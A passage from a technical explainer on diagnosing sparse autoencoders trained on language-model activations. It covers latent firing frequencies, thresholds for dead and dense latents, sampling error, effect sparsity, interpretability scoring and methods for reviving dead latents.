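# Effect sparsity and latent firing frequencies as diagnostics of sparse autoencoders

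## Sparse dictionaries and the question of their quality

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope the entries stand for things a person can name, such as a writing system or a topic. SAEs have been common in interpretability research since 2023, and some are very large. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained one with 16 million entries on GPT-4 (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024).

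Researchers have no list of correct entries to check a dictionary against, so they rely on indirect measurements. Two kinds are easy to compute. One counts how often each entry is used, and the other removes a single entry and measures how much of the model's later computation changes. It is much less clear what these measurements show about the dictionary.

### Tokens, directions and superposition

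A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it holds a vector (768 numbers in GPT-2 small), and each layer reads that vector and adds its output to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

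Most neurons in such a network do not stand for a single concept. In a small language model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, worked out on very small networks. Suppose that a model represents each feature as a direction in activation space. Only *n* directions in an *n*-dimensional space can be exactly at right angles, but the number that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A model can therefore store many more features than it has dimensions, but the features then interfere, so that when one is active, others look slightly active too. If features are rare, they are seldom active together and the interference does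 little harm. Elhage and colleagues gave a toy network five features and two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. They said it was unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

If it does carry over, an activation is a sum of a few directions from a list with many more entries than the activation vector has dimensions. An SAE is an attempt to learn that list.

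### The autoencoder

For an activation $x$ with $d$ numbers, an SAE with $n$ hidden units computes

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}.$$

The first equation is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Each hidden unit is called a latent, and it fires when $z_i > 0$. Row *i* of $W_{enc}$ is the latent's encoder direction, which determines when it fires. Column *i* of $W_{dec}$ is its decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The decoder directions make up the dictionary. Normally $n$ is much larger than $d$. Bricken and colleagues focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents for a layer of 512 neurons, and trained others with up to 131,072 latents.

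Training minimises a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z),$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and $S$ penalises the use of many latents at once. The quantity one would like to penalise is the number of nonzero entries in $z$. Its average over tokens is the L0 of the SAE. A count has no useful gradient, however, so early SAEs penalised the L1 norm, the sum of the activations. This has a known side effect: the penalty falls on the size of activations as well as their number, and so it shrinks all of them towards zero.

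The function $\sigma$ differs between architectures. A ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jumping Ahead* that, with a ReLU, a latent's input may be slightly above zero in contexts where its feature is absent. Lowering the encoder bias removes these false activations, but it also makes the latent's activation too small when the feature is present. Their JumpReLU gives each latent its own positive threshold $\theta$, setting inputs below $\theta$ to zero and leaving those above it unchanged. They train it with an L0 penalty, using an estimated gradient for inputs close to the threshold. TopK, which Gao and colleagues used, keeps the *k* largest values at each token and sets the rest to zero. It needs no penalty because L0 equals *k*, but it forces every token to use the same number of latents regardless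 of the text's complexity.

L0 is also the sum of the latents' firing frequencies, where a latent's firing frequency is the fraction of tokens on which it is active. In a TopK SAE with 32,768 latents and *k* = 32, the average latent fires on about 0.1% of tokens. But L0 would still be 32 if 32 latents fired on every token and the other 32,736 never fired. This is the simplest reason to look at each latent's frequency separately.

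### Why reconstruction and L0 are not enough

The standard way to compare two SAEs is to fix L0 and measure which one reconstructs activations better. Researchers report the mean squared error, or the explained variance, which is one minus the ratio of the error to the variance of the activations. They also measure how much the language model's loss increases when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$. This increase is often scored relative to the increase from setting $x$ to zero, which can mislead, because zeroing the residual stream harms predictions so much that almost any reconstruction scores well. The 16-million-latent SAE of Gao and colleagues scored 98.2% on this measure, but on another of their measures, GPT-4 with that SAE inserted predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

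Even with a perfect measure of reconstruction, a deeper problem would remain. Gao and colleagues point out in a footnote that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token can reconstruct perfectly, provided it has an entry for every point in activation space and an encoder that picks the right one. Such an SAE has zero error and the lowest possible L0, but it has learned nothing about what activations have in common, and its latents show no more similarity between two tokens of Arabic text than between any other two. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) repeat the argument in *SAEBench*, the standard suite of SAE benchmarks, and call the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity "necessary but not sufficient".

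A finite dictionary has to reuse its entries, but it can still reconstruct activations well without finding the correct latents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) shows this with synthetic activations built from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. The SAEs had exactly 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the data in a way that isn't possible with real activations, where the true values are unknown. When some directions were much more frequent than others, as is likely in language, all four architectures explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them among the most frequent. TopK recovered 43%, and it recovered nearly all of them in an easier version where every direction was equally common. The gap between reconstruction and recovery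 therefore depends on the architecture and the data.

Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of dictionary quality, comparable to test loss elsewhere in machine learning. They tried the total information in the dictionary and its activations, but it did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. They ended up using a mixture of manual inspection, reconstruction loss, toy models and the distribution of firing frequencies. They called the last of these "an extremely useful guide", while admitting that there was much about it they did not understand.

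### One latent, measured twice

The best-known latent in their paper, A/1/3450, responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent fires. That share rises from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5. The latent does not fire on all Arabic text, but related latents cover some of what it misses, such as the prefix "al-".

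A firing count records only how often a latent fires, not what it fires on. But comparing counts across a whole dictionary makes unusual latents quick to find. Of the 4,096 latents, 168 were dead, never firing in 100 million examples, and another 292 fired on fewer than one example in a million. By contrast, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that some latents, fewer than 0.06% of a dictionary of about 131,000, fired on more than 10% of tokens.

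Ablation tests how a latent affects the model's output. Bricken and colleagues ran a text through the model up to the relevant layer, subtracted the Arabic latent's contribution from the activation, and ran the rest of the model. Predictions of Arabic tokens got worse. In one example the only prediction that improved was a full stop, which Arabic shares with other scripts. They also computed the latent's direct effect on each logit. The effect was close to zero for most of the vocabulary but strongly positive for a small, separate group of tokens, mainly Arabic characters and the bytes that encode them.

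Effect sparsity measures that kind of concentration. Gao and colleagues proposed it on the hypothesis that if a model's computation is sparse, its natural features will have sparse effects as well as sparse activations. Their version estimates how many vocabulary tokens an ablation effectively changes. Firing frequencies partly reflect the choices of whoever trained the SAE, because a sparsity penalty or a fixed *k* acts directly on their sum. By contrast, standard training never uses the model's later layers. As Bricken and colleagues stress, a sensible downstream effect is therefore evidence that the latent reflects the model and not only a pattern in the text.

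### Interpretability scores

Testing whether either diagnostic predicts interpretability requires a separate measure of interpretability, which is usually automatic. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a typical procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They record a dictionary's activations over 10 million tokens of text. For each latent, they show a language model 40 short excerpts on which the latent fires, with the active tokens marked, and ask for an explanation. A language model then uses the explanation to predict the latent's behaviour on other excerpts.

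Scores differ in what the judge predicts. In simulation, it estimates the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation with the true values. In detection, it predicts only whether an excerpt activates the latent. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. All three scores depend on the explanation as much as on the latent, so an imprecise explanation can score well if the test is lenient. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every use of "stop" still got a high simulation score because the test seldom penalized overly broad predictions.

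Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, measure how interpretable a latent is without generating an explanation of it. In their intruder detection task, a judge sees five excerpts, four that activate the latent and one that does not, and tries to pick out the one that does not. Paulo and Belrose judged 56 latents themselves and averaged 65% accuracy, compared with 20% for random guessing. Scores from the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 correlated closely with theirs (rank correlation 0.85). The sample is small and the human judges had a stake in the result, but it suggests that people can often recognise what a latent responds to without putting it into words.

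Such scores are more reliable as averages than as rankings. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports a mean of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004 over five runs of the automated score on the same SAE. Rankings of individual latents were much less stable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch et al., 2026) found that when the sample of example texts was redrawn, the ten best latents under simulation or detection overlapped with the previous ten about as much as expected by chance. Noise this large can hide a real correlation between individual latents' scores and their firing frequency or effect sparsity.

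### Three meanings of a healthy dictionary

Researchers use the "health" of an SAE to mean several things. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists many metrics in an appendix, including explained variance and L0, and proposes some of them as possible measures of SAE health. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, derive five criteria for a good dictionary: no redundant latents, complete coverage, one concept per latent, no dead units and few active latents per input. Three broader senses are enough for judging diagnostics. A dictionary may be healthy in the sense that training used its capacity, that people can explain its latents, or that its latents match what the model computes.

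These qualities don't always occur together in practice. The dictionary that contained the Arabic latent wasted about a tenth of its capacity on dead and ultra-rare latents, but most of the others were still easy to interpret. A latent can also be easy to explain without reflecting any computation the model has learned. When Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a transformer whose weights they had shuffled at random, it still produced many latents that fired on a single recognisable token, a pattern that came from the text alone.

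Korznikov and colleagues made the same point with real language models. They trained SAEs whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. The latents scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary training. This striking result is a little less damning than it sounds, because a vector can meet that constraint and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a quite different direction, which left room to learn. When they froze the encoder at its random starting values, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Yet just 1% of that SAE's latents were dead, so it looked excellent by that measure even though its latents responded to random directions.

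Zhang and Wang describe a subtler case in an SAE for Pythia-160M, a small open model. One latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They rarely fire together, and each has a clear description, but injecting either decoder direction changes the logits in nearly the same way. The dictionary may have split one of the model's directions into two latents, and neither the firing counts nor the explanations would reveal this.

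Firing frequency clearly bears on whether training used the dictionary's capacity, and effect sparsity is at least related to the model's computation. It is a further claim that a latent with an unusual frequency is hard to explain, or that one with a concentrated effect corresponds to something the model represents. The question for each diagnostic is therefore which of the three kinds of health it gives information about, and how much.

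## Measuring how often each latent fires

Measuring firing frequencies takes one pass over a body of text. The language model processes the text, the SAE encodes each activation, and a counter for each latent goes up by one whenever that latent is active. Dividing each counter by the number of tokens gives that latent's frequency. Published figures differ a great deal because researchers choose different tokens and different thresholds for counting a latent as active.

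### Choosing the tokens

How often a latent fires depends on the text used to measure it. The Arabic latent described earlier would look dead on English-only text but could well count as dense on Arabic newspapers. Researchers usually measure on the kind of text the SAE was trained on. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) did this in *Gemma Scope* for the large set of open SAEs that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) trained some SAEs on one web corpus, OpenWebText, and measured their firing frequencies on 100 million tokens of another, C4. This is reasonable, but a latent that is rare on C4 may have been more common in training.

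The next choice is the context length, the number of tokens in each sequence the model reads. It matters because some latents respond to position. Gao and colleagues used sequences of 64 tokens. The densest latent in their GPT-2 small SAEs fired more and more towards the end of the sequence, and on about 40% of tokens overall. The second densest fired more towards the beginning, and on about 35% of tokens overall. These figures may not hold at 1,024 tokens, the length Lieberum and colleagues used. Context lengths can also differ within one set of results. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a web page of statistics for one Gemma Scope SAE, lists a context size of 1,024 for the SAE but 128 for the test of interpretability.

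Whether to count the first position in a sequence needs a separate decision. Gao and colleagues found that in most layers of GPT-2 small, the activation there is more than ten times as large as at other positions. The first position makes up 1.6% of the tokens in sequences of 64 and 0.1% in sequences of 1,024, so a latent that fired only there would pass a 1% threshold with the shorter sequences but not with the longer ones. Gao and colleagues also describe a latent that has large activations only at the first position but fires weakly elsewhere, for about 30% of tokens in all. They suspect that the weak activations are interference. Leaving out the first position would hardly change this latent's frequency, but it would remove the only activations that make sense.

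Padding, the filler that brings short texts up to full length, should not count. If a fifth of all positions were padding, any latent that fired on it would look dense, and the measured frequency of every other latent would fall by a fifth. Lieberum and colleagues excluded padding and the markers for the start and end of a text from both training and measurement.

Filtering sometimes removes far more tokens. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, studied a model that writes reports on chest X-rays and takes in each image as 1,369 tokens. They kept only the last token of each image and dropped the standard wording of the prompt. Their training samples averaged about 3,400 tokens each, and filtering reduced the total from some 530 million tokens to 34.7 million. The study's firing frequencies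 therefore cover only roughly one token in fifteen, and they could be quite different over the whole input.

Researchers then plot a histogram of the base-10 logarithm of the frequencies. On an ordinary axis, almost every latent would fall into the first bar, since frequencies run from above 0.1 to below one in a million. The logarithm causes two problems at the left edge. First, zero has no logarithm, so latents that never fired either disappear from the plot or need an invented value. Neuronpedia's histogram comes from 4,096,000 tokens, so a single firing corresponds to −6.6. The axis extends to −10, but any latent plotted below −6.6 never fired in those tokens. Second, counts are whole numbers, so one, two and three firings fall at −6.6, −6.3 and −6.1 with nothing between them. Narrow bars can make these steps look like separate groups of latents.

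### Frequencies sum to L0

Let $a_{i,t}$ be 1 if latent $i$ fires on token $t$ and 0 otherwise. With $N$ tokens and $n$ latents, the frequency of latent $i$ is $f_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t a_{i,t}$. Adding up the frequencies and swapping the order of the sums proves the identity mentioned earlier:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_{i,t} = L_0,$$

because the inner sum counts the latents active on token $t$. The mean frequency is therefore $L_0/n$. It holds for any architecture and any text, provided that both sides use the same tokens. It is also a handy check on the code: in a TopK SAE, frequencies that do not add up to *k* usually mean that the count included or skipped the wrong positions.

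For a dictionary of 131,072 latents with an L0 of 32, the mean firing frequency is 32/131,072, or about 0.00024, which is once in 4,096 tokens. This mean depends only on the width and L0, both of which the researcher chooses. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs for the Gemma 3 models with widths from about 16,000 to a million latents and target L0s from 10 to 150. Across these settings, the mean frequency ranges from about 0.00001 to 0.009. A difference in raw frequencies between two such dictionaries therefore mostly reflects their settings.

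The mean also does not show how unevenly the firings are distributed. Suppose ten of the 131,072 latents each fire on 40% of tokens. On average, they account for 4 of the 32 latents active on a token. They are less than 0.01% of the dictionary but produce an eighth of all its firings, and they would have an eighth of the weight in a frequency-weighted interpretability score. The other 131,062 latents account for the remaining 28, and their mean frequency is 0.00021, only slightly lower than the mean for the whole dictionary. Neither the mean nor the percentage of dense latents makes these ten latents noticeable.

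Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that up to 0.06% of latents fired on more than 10% of tokens, which is as many as 78 latents in a dictionary of this size. On an average token, 78 such latents would make up about 8 or more of the active latents, in SAEs whose L0 was below 100, so they would contribute a much larger share of the reconstruction than their share of the dictionary suggests.

### Sampling error

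A measured firing frequency is an estimate from a sample of tokens, and the sample is often too small for rare latents. If firings were independent, a latent with true frequency $p$ would have a chance of $(1-p)^N \approx e^{-Np}$ of never firing in $N$ tokens. For a frequency of one in a million and a sample of a million tokens, this chance is $e^{-1}$, so about 37% of such latents would look dead.

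If a latent never fires in $N$ tokens, the 95% upper bound on its firing frequency $p$ is about $3/N$, because the chance of no firings falls to 5% when $Np = -\ln 0.05 \approx 3$. A latent that does not fire in 10 million tokens may still fire as often as three times per 10 million on average. Calling a latent "dead" therefore means only that it did not fire in the sample.

Frequency estimates are much more accurate for common latents than for rare ones. If firings are independent, the relative error is about one over the square root of the number of firings. In a sample of 10 million tokens, a latent with the mean frequency of 0.00024 fires about 2,400 times, so the error is about 2%. A latent with a frequency of one in a million fires about ten times, so the error is about 32%.

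Labels based on a firing threshold are also unreliable when the threshold is close to the lowest frequency the sample can measure. Rajamanoharan and colleagues called a latent dead if it fired on fewer than one in 10 million tokens, using a sample of 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 10.24 million positions before excluding special tokens. One firing in that many is just under the threshold, so a latent counted as dead if it fired once or never. A latent whose true frequency was twice the threshold would still have had a 39% chance of being labelled dead. The total number of dead latents may be about right, because errors in the other direction partly cancel these, but the label on any single latent near the threshold is close to random.

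All of these figures assume independent firings, but firings in text cluster. A document about chess has chess notation throughout, and the next thousand documents may have none. If a latent with a frequency of one in a million fires in bursts of 20, a burst begins on average once in 20 million tokens, and the chance of seeing no firings in a million tokens is 95% instead of 37%. With bursts of this size, the upper bound for a silent latent rises from $3/N$ to $60/N$. The error for the latent at the mean frequency, with 2,400 firings in about 120 bursts, rises from 2% to 9%.

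Sun and colleagues found latents in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B that stay active over long stretches of consecutive tokens, often until the topic changes. Those latents are dense, so their frequencies are still fairly easy to measure, but the frequency of a rare latent tied to a topic would be much harder to measure. The remedy is to count documents as well as tokens. If a latent doesn't fire in any of 10,000 unrelated documents, it probably fires in fewer than 0.03% of documents, however long its bursts are. For the same number of tokens, many short documents are therefore better than a few long ones, at least for finding rare latents.

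### The usual shape of the histogram

Gao and colleagues measured their TopK SAEs on 15 million tokens and found that the logarithm of firing frequency had a roughly Gaussian distribution. They did not find the separate cluster of ultra-rare latents that Anthropic's researchers had reported in 2023. Their training method may have helped shape the low-frequency tail, because it gives an extra training signal to any latent that has not fired for 10 million tokens. This makes one in 10 million a soft lower limit on frequency.

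When the logarithms of the firing frequencies are Gaussian, the typical latent fires much less often than the mean, because a few frequent latents raise the mean. If, for illustration, the standard deviation were one unit on the log10 axis, the median would be one-fourteenth of the mean. In the dictionary with a mean of 0.00024, half the latents would then fire on fewer than one token in 58,000.

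Gao and colleagues found that the hump's peak also shifts towards lower frequencies as the dictionary widens with *k* held fixed, as they expected, since more latents share the same number of active places. Lieberum and colleagues saw the same shift in SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, whose widths ran from 16,384 to 524,288 latents at an L0 of about 50. Across that range the mean firing frequency has to fall from 0.003 to 0.0001. A lower peak in a wider dictionary is therefore not a sign of a fault or of finer concepts, although wide SAEs do often split one general latent into several specialised ones.

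The right-hand end of the histogram is less regular. In the SAEs of Lieberum and colleagues, a small cluster of ultra-high-frequency latents remained at the far right while the rest of the histogram moved left. For the successor release, McDougall and colleagues measured firing frequencies on 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Most latents were again rare, with a long tail towards higher frequencies, but none fired on more than 10% of tokens. McDougall and colleagues had added a penalty on high-frequency latents to the training loss. The right tail therefore depends partly on the training objective, and the absence of high-frequency latents from a histogram does not mean that the language model has no frequently active features.

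The histogram of latent frequencies can differ from that of the model's own features. Nobody knows the feature frequencies for a real model, but a synthetic one shows how the difference can arise. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 known features whose base firing probabilities follow a Zipfian curve from 0.4 down to 0.0005, with a few common features and very many rare ones. On average 34 features are active at once, so the mean frequency is 0.0021. They recommend testing SAEs with only 4,096 latents, since SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. At an L0 of 34, such an SAE has a mean frequency of 0.0083, four times that of the features. A Zipfian curve also puts most features at the lowest frequencies, so their histogram peaks at its left edge instead of forming a Gaussian hump. Researchers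 have usually observed a Gaussian hump in trained TopK SAEs, and a dictionary that departs from it deserves a closer look, though there is no evidence that the hump is the correct shape.

### Thresholds for "dead" and "dense"

Researchers usually reduce the histogram to two counts, one for each end. Their definitions differ, sometimes by several orders of magnitude.

| Label | Rule | Source |
|---|---|---|
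| Dead | No firing in 10 million tokens | Gao and colleagues |
| Dead | Fewer than one firing per 10 million tokens, measured on about 10 million | Rajamanoharan and colleagues |
| Dead | No firing in the evaluation set | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso |
| Dead, for interpretability scoring | Threshold of 15 firings in 2 million tokens | Neuronpedia |
| High frequency | Above 1% of tokens | Rajamanoharan and colleagues |
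| Very high frequency | Above 10% of tokens | Rajamanoharan and colleagues |
| Dense | Above 10% of tokens; above 20% in one analysis | Sun and colleagues |

Neuronpedia's threshold for scoring is 7.5 firings per million tokens. A latent that fires once in a million tokens would almost certainly fall below it, but would fire about ten times in the 10 million tokens used by Gao and colleagues and count as alive. The stricter rule is practical because testing interpretability requires examples. It is harmless for the SAE on that page, which has 16,384 latents, an L0 of 80 and a mean frequency of 0.005. In a dictionary of a million latents with an L0 of 10, however, the mean is only slightly above the threshold. Because the median is normally below the mean, more than half of that dictionary would probably count as dead under this rule.

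Some definitions of a dead latent do not translate into a frequency. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, called a latent dead if it was silent for five consecutive batches, and reported that 43% of the latents in a TopK SAE were dead at an L0 of 32. Five batches would be about 20,000 tokens at 4,096 tokens per batch, a common size in earlier work, but about 655,000 at the batch size Gao and colleagues used. Olmo and colleagues trained on only about 14 million tokens, so a window of 10 million would have covered most of the run. Their figure is useful for comparing the SAEs within their study, where the best alternative had 29% dead latents, but not for comparing them with SAEs from other studies.

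Changing the threshold for counting dense latents can reverse a conclusion. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared TopK and JumpReLU SAEs with Gated SAEs, an earlier design, applying two thresholds to the same dictionaries and tokens. Gated SAEs consistently had the fewest latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens. But they had about as many latents above 1% as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more among SAEs with higher L0 and better reconstruction.

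Sun and colleagues counted the dense latents in every layer of Gemma 2 2B at four thresholds. At 5% and 10%, the counts peaked suddenly in some of the first five layers, but at 20% and 30% these peaks vanished. In the SAE for the last layer, they list seven latents that affect the next token's first letter, with frequencies between 11% and 16%. All seven are dense under their main definition, but none would be at 20%. Millions of tokens are enough to estimate a frequency of 15% quite precisely, so this difference comes from where the threshold divides a continuous distribution, not from sampling error.

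A fixed percentage threshold also means different things in different dictionaries. Ten percent is about 400 times the mean frequency with 131,072 latents and an L0 of 32, but 20 times the mean for the SAE on Neuronpedia's page. Bouzid and colleagues used 16,384 latents with an average of 256 active, so their mean of 1.6% was already above the 1% threshold for "high frequency". Gao and colleagues trained one SAE with 2,048 latents and *k* = 512, for a mean of 25%, so classifying its latents as dense at 10% is almost uninformative.

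### What to report

No single threshold would suit all of these dictionaries, but a short set of figures lets readers apply their own:

- the corpus, the number of tokens and documents, the context length, and the positions left out of the count;
- the number of latents and the L0 on those same tokens, which together fix the mean frequency;
- the histogram of log10 frequency, with silent latents in a separate bar, and the median;
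- the number of latents that never fired, with the bound of $3/N$ and a warning that clustering makes it too low, and the number that fired fewer than ten times;
- the number of latents above 1%, 10% and 20%, and the share of L0 that each group takes up.

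## Dead and very rare latents

Most latents at the far left of a firing-frequency histogram are by-products of training. Some never learned a direction that improved the reconstruction, and others could not fire even before training began. The cause determines which remedy works and affects how much one can infer about the rest of the dictionary from the number of dead latents.

### How a latent dies

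Take an SAE with a ReLU and an L1 penalty. Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the reconstruction error on a token and $d_i$ the decoder direction of latent $i$. When the latent fires, the derivative of the loss with respect to its activation is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = -2\, d_i \cdot e + \lambda.$$

The first term is negative if $d_i$ points towards something the reconstruction still lacks, and gradient descent then tends to raise the activation. The second term, from the penalty, always lowers it. If the decoder direction is no better than random, $d_i \cdot e$ is small and negative about as often as it is positive, so on average only $\lambda$ remains. Gradient descent then lowers the latent's bias and turns its encoder direction away from the inputs that activated it, so the latent fires less often.

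The latent could still recover if its decoder direction improved, but this can happen only on tokens where the latent fires, because the gradient for $d_i$ is $-2 z_i e$. There are fewer and fewer of those tokens. Once the latent fires on none, the slope of the ReLU is zero on every token, so the encoder gets no gradient either. A latent therefore survives only if its decoder direction becomes useful before the penalty stops it from firing.

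TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but a latent that never ranks among the *k* largest also gets no gradient. Bricken and colleagues saw more latents die with high learning rates, small batches, many tokens from the same text, and long training runs.

### A cluster that looked like a discovery

Some latents nearly die but still fire very occasionally. In one dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found two peaks in the histogram of firing frequencies, one near $10^{-5}$ and the other near $10^{-7}$. On informal inspection, almost all the latents around the higher-frequency peak were interpretable, and almost none around the lower-frequency peak were. Longer training killed more of the ultra-rare latents. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the lower-frequency cluster was probably an artifact of training but did not know its cause.

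Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, replicated the work on another one-layer model and summarised the results in a comment published with Bricken and colleagues' paper. He found no dead latents, but more than half of the dictionary formed an ultra-rare cluster with firing frequencies below $10^{-4}$. These latents had almost the same encoder direction, and on one input 95% of them fired together. An SAE trained from a different random seed produced the same direction, which Nanda took as a sign that it reflected something about the language model and was not just an artifact of the autoencoder. But he could not work out what the direction meant, and the latents' decoder directions had nothing in common. When he trained an SAE constrained to be orthogonal to the shared direction, a new ultra-rare cluster formed around a different one.

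The February 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes from Anthropic, the AI company where Bricken and colleagues work, offered an explanation. Their SAEs read the activations of neurons, some of which are only weakly active across the whole dataset. The SAE subtracts a learned bias from its input before encoding it, which leaves a weakly active neuron $j$ with nearly the same nonzero value $c_j$ on every token. Suppose that lowering latent $i$'s activation $z_i$ would reduce the loss, so that $g = \partial \mathcal{L}/\partial z_i$ is positive. A gradient step of size $\eta$ then changes the latent's weight on neuron $j$ by $-\eta g c_j$. Whatever the sign of $c_j$, this lowers the latent's input by about $\eta g c_j^2$ on every token, as a lower bias would.

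Every latent without a useful decoder direction therefore moves along $-c$, while its weights on the other neurons shrink towards zero. This is why these latents share an encoder direction. The direction is similar across seeds because $c$ depends mainly on the language model and its data, which both SAEs shared. The decoder directions look random because they change only when the latent fires, and these latents hardly ever fire. Anthropic concluded that the cluster was just a consequence of the L1 penalty suppressing latents before they learned a useful direction.

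The explanation is a hypothesis from a short note, though some of its implications were checked on larger models. The TopK SAEs of Gao and colleagues have no L1 penalty and no such cluster, which fits the hypothesis, but their methods for reducing dead latents could also explain why the cluster is absent.

Agreement between seeds is normally good evidence that an SAE has found something real, but here it only ruled out an accident of random initialisation, because a systematic fault of training replicates just as reliably as a feature does. The decoder directions, which are what latents add to the reconstruction, gave better evidence, and they did not agree even within one SAE. It is therefore safer to compare decoder directions across seeds than encoder directions, or at least to compare both.

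### Latents that start out dead

A constant part of the input can also kill latents before the first training step. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with identical settings on many kinds of network. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structures of molecules. In the protein model ESM3, the share ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on the layer.

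If $\mu$ is the mean activation and $w_i$ the latent's encoder direction, the latent's input before any biases is

$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu).$$

The first term is the same for every token. If it is large and negative, no token can bring the sum above zero and the latent never fires. If it is large and positive, the latent fires on everything. The size of the problem depends on $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert / \lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\sigma$ holds the standard deviation of each dimension. For randomly initialised encoder directions, Simon and colleagues derive the expected share of latents that a ReLU silences from the start:

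$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi(-C/\gamma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $C$ is about 4.26 for a sample of 100,000 tokens. The formula gives 0.001% at $\gamma = 1$, 20% at $\gamma = 5$ and 39% at $\gamma = 15$, roughly the value for AlphaFold3. It levels off at 50%, because about half of all random directions point away from the mean. With TopK the toll is much higher. At large $\gamma$ the same *k* latents, those most closely aligned with the mean, win on every token, and the dead share approaches $1 - k/n$.

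Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ correlated strongly with the initial death rate, with rank correlations of 0.82 for the ReLU effect and 0.89 for the TopK effect. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried, so this cause matters most for protein and vision models. The same number of dead latents can therefore result from a poor training recipe in one network and a large mean activation in another.

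### Bringing latents back

Bricken and colleagues resampled dead latents, which means they gave them new weights. At four points in the first 100,000 training steps, they looked for latents that had not fired for 12,500 steps, or about 100 million tokens. They ran the SAE on 819,200 inputs and drew one for each dead latent, with probability proportional to the square of its loss, so badly reconstructed inputs were more likely to be chosen. They scaled the chosen input to length one and used it as the latent's decoder direction. They set the encoder weights to a much shorter copy, so that at first the latent fired only weakly and on similar inputs. The loss still jumped after each resampling, and resampling too often made training diverge. Researchers still use the method. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) includes a variant that picks inputs uniformly at random and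 copies the reconstruction error instead of the input.

Ghost gradients, from the January issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), leave the weights in place and add an artificial gradient. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect the latents that have not fired for two million tokens and run a second pass with only those, replacing the ReLU with an exponential. An exponential has a positive slope everywhere, so even a latent far below zero gets a gradient.
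2. Scale the output to half the length of the main reconstruction error. Because the output is then too small, the gradient tends to increase the latents' activations.
3. Measure how far this output is from the error.
4. Scale the result to match the ordinary reconstruction loss and add it to the total.

This often left no dead latents, though it roughly doubled the computation the SAE required. Its benefits later became less clear. A month later, Anthropic reported a bug that had applied ghost gradients to every latent at the start of training, and the training loss was better with the bug than without it. On larger models the method made little difference. By March, Anthropic had made other changes to training and no longer saw meaningful gains from several of its earlier interventions. The recipe it published on its Transformer Circuits Thread website in April used neither resampling nor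 ghost gradients. It started $\lambda$ at zero and raised it to its full value over the first 5% of training, and fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end. That fits the mechanism above, since a weak penalty gives latents time to find a useful direction.

Gao and colleagues combined two other methods. The simpler one, tied initialisation, starts each encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction and then lets the two change independently. Early in training, $\hat{x}$ is close to $b_{pre}$, so the error is close to $x - b_{pre}$. At that stage, a latent with parallel directions fires when $d_i \cdot (x - b_{pre})$ is positive, which is exactly when adding a little of $d_i$ reduces the error.

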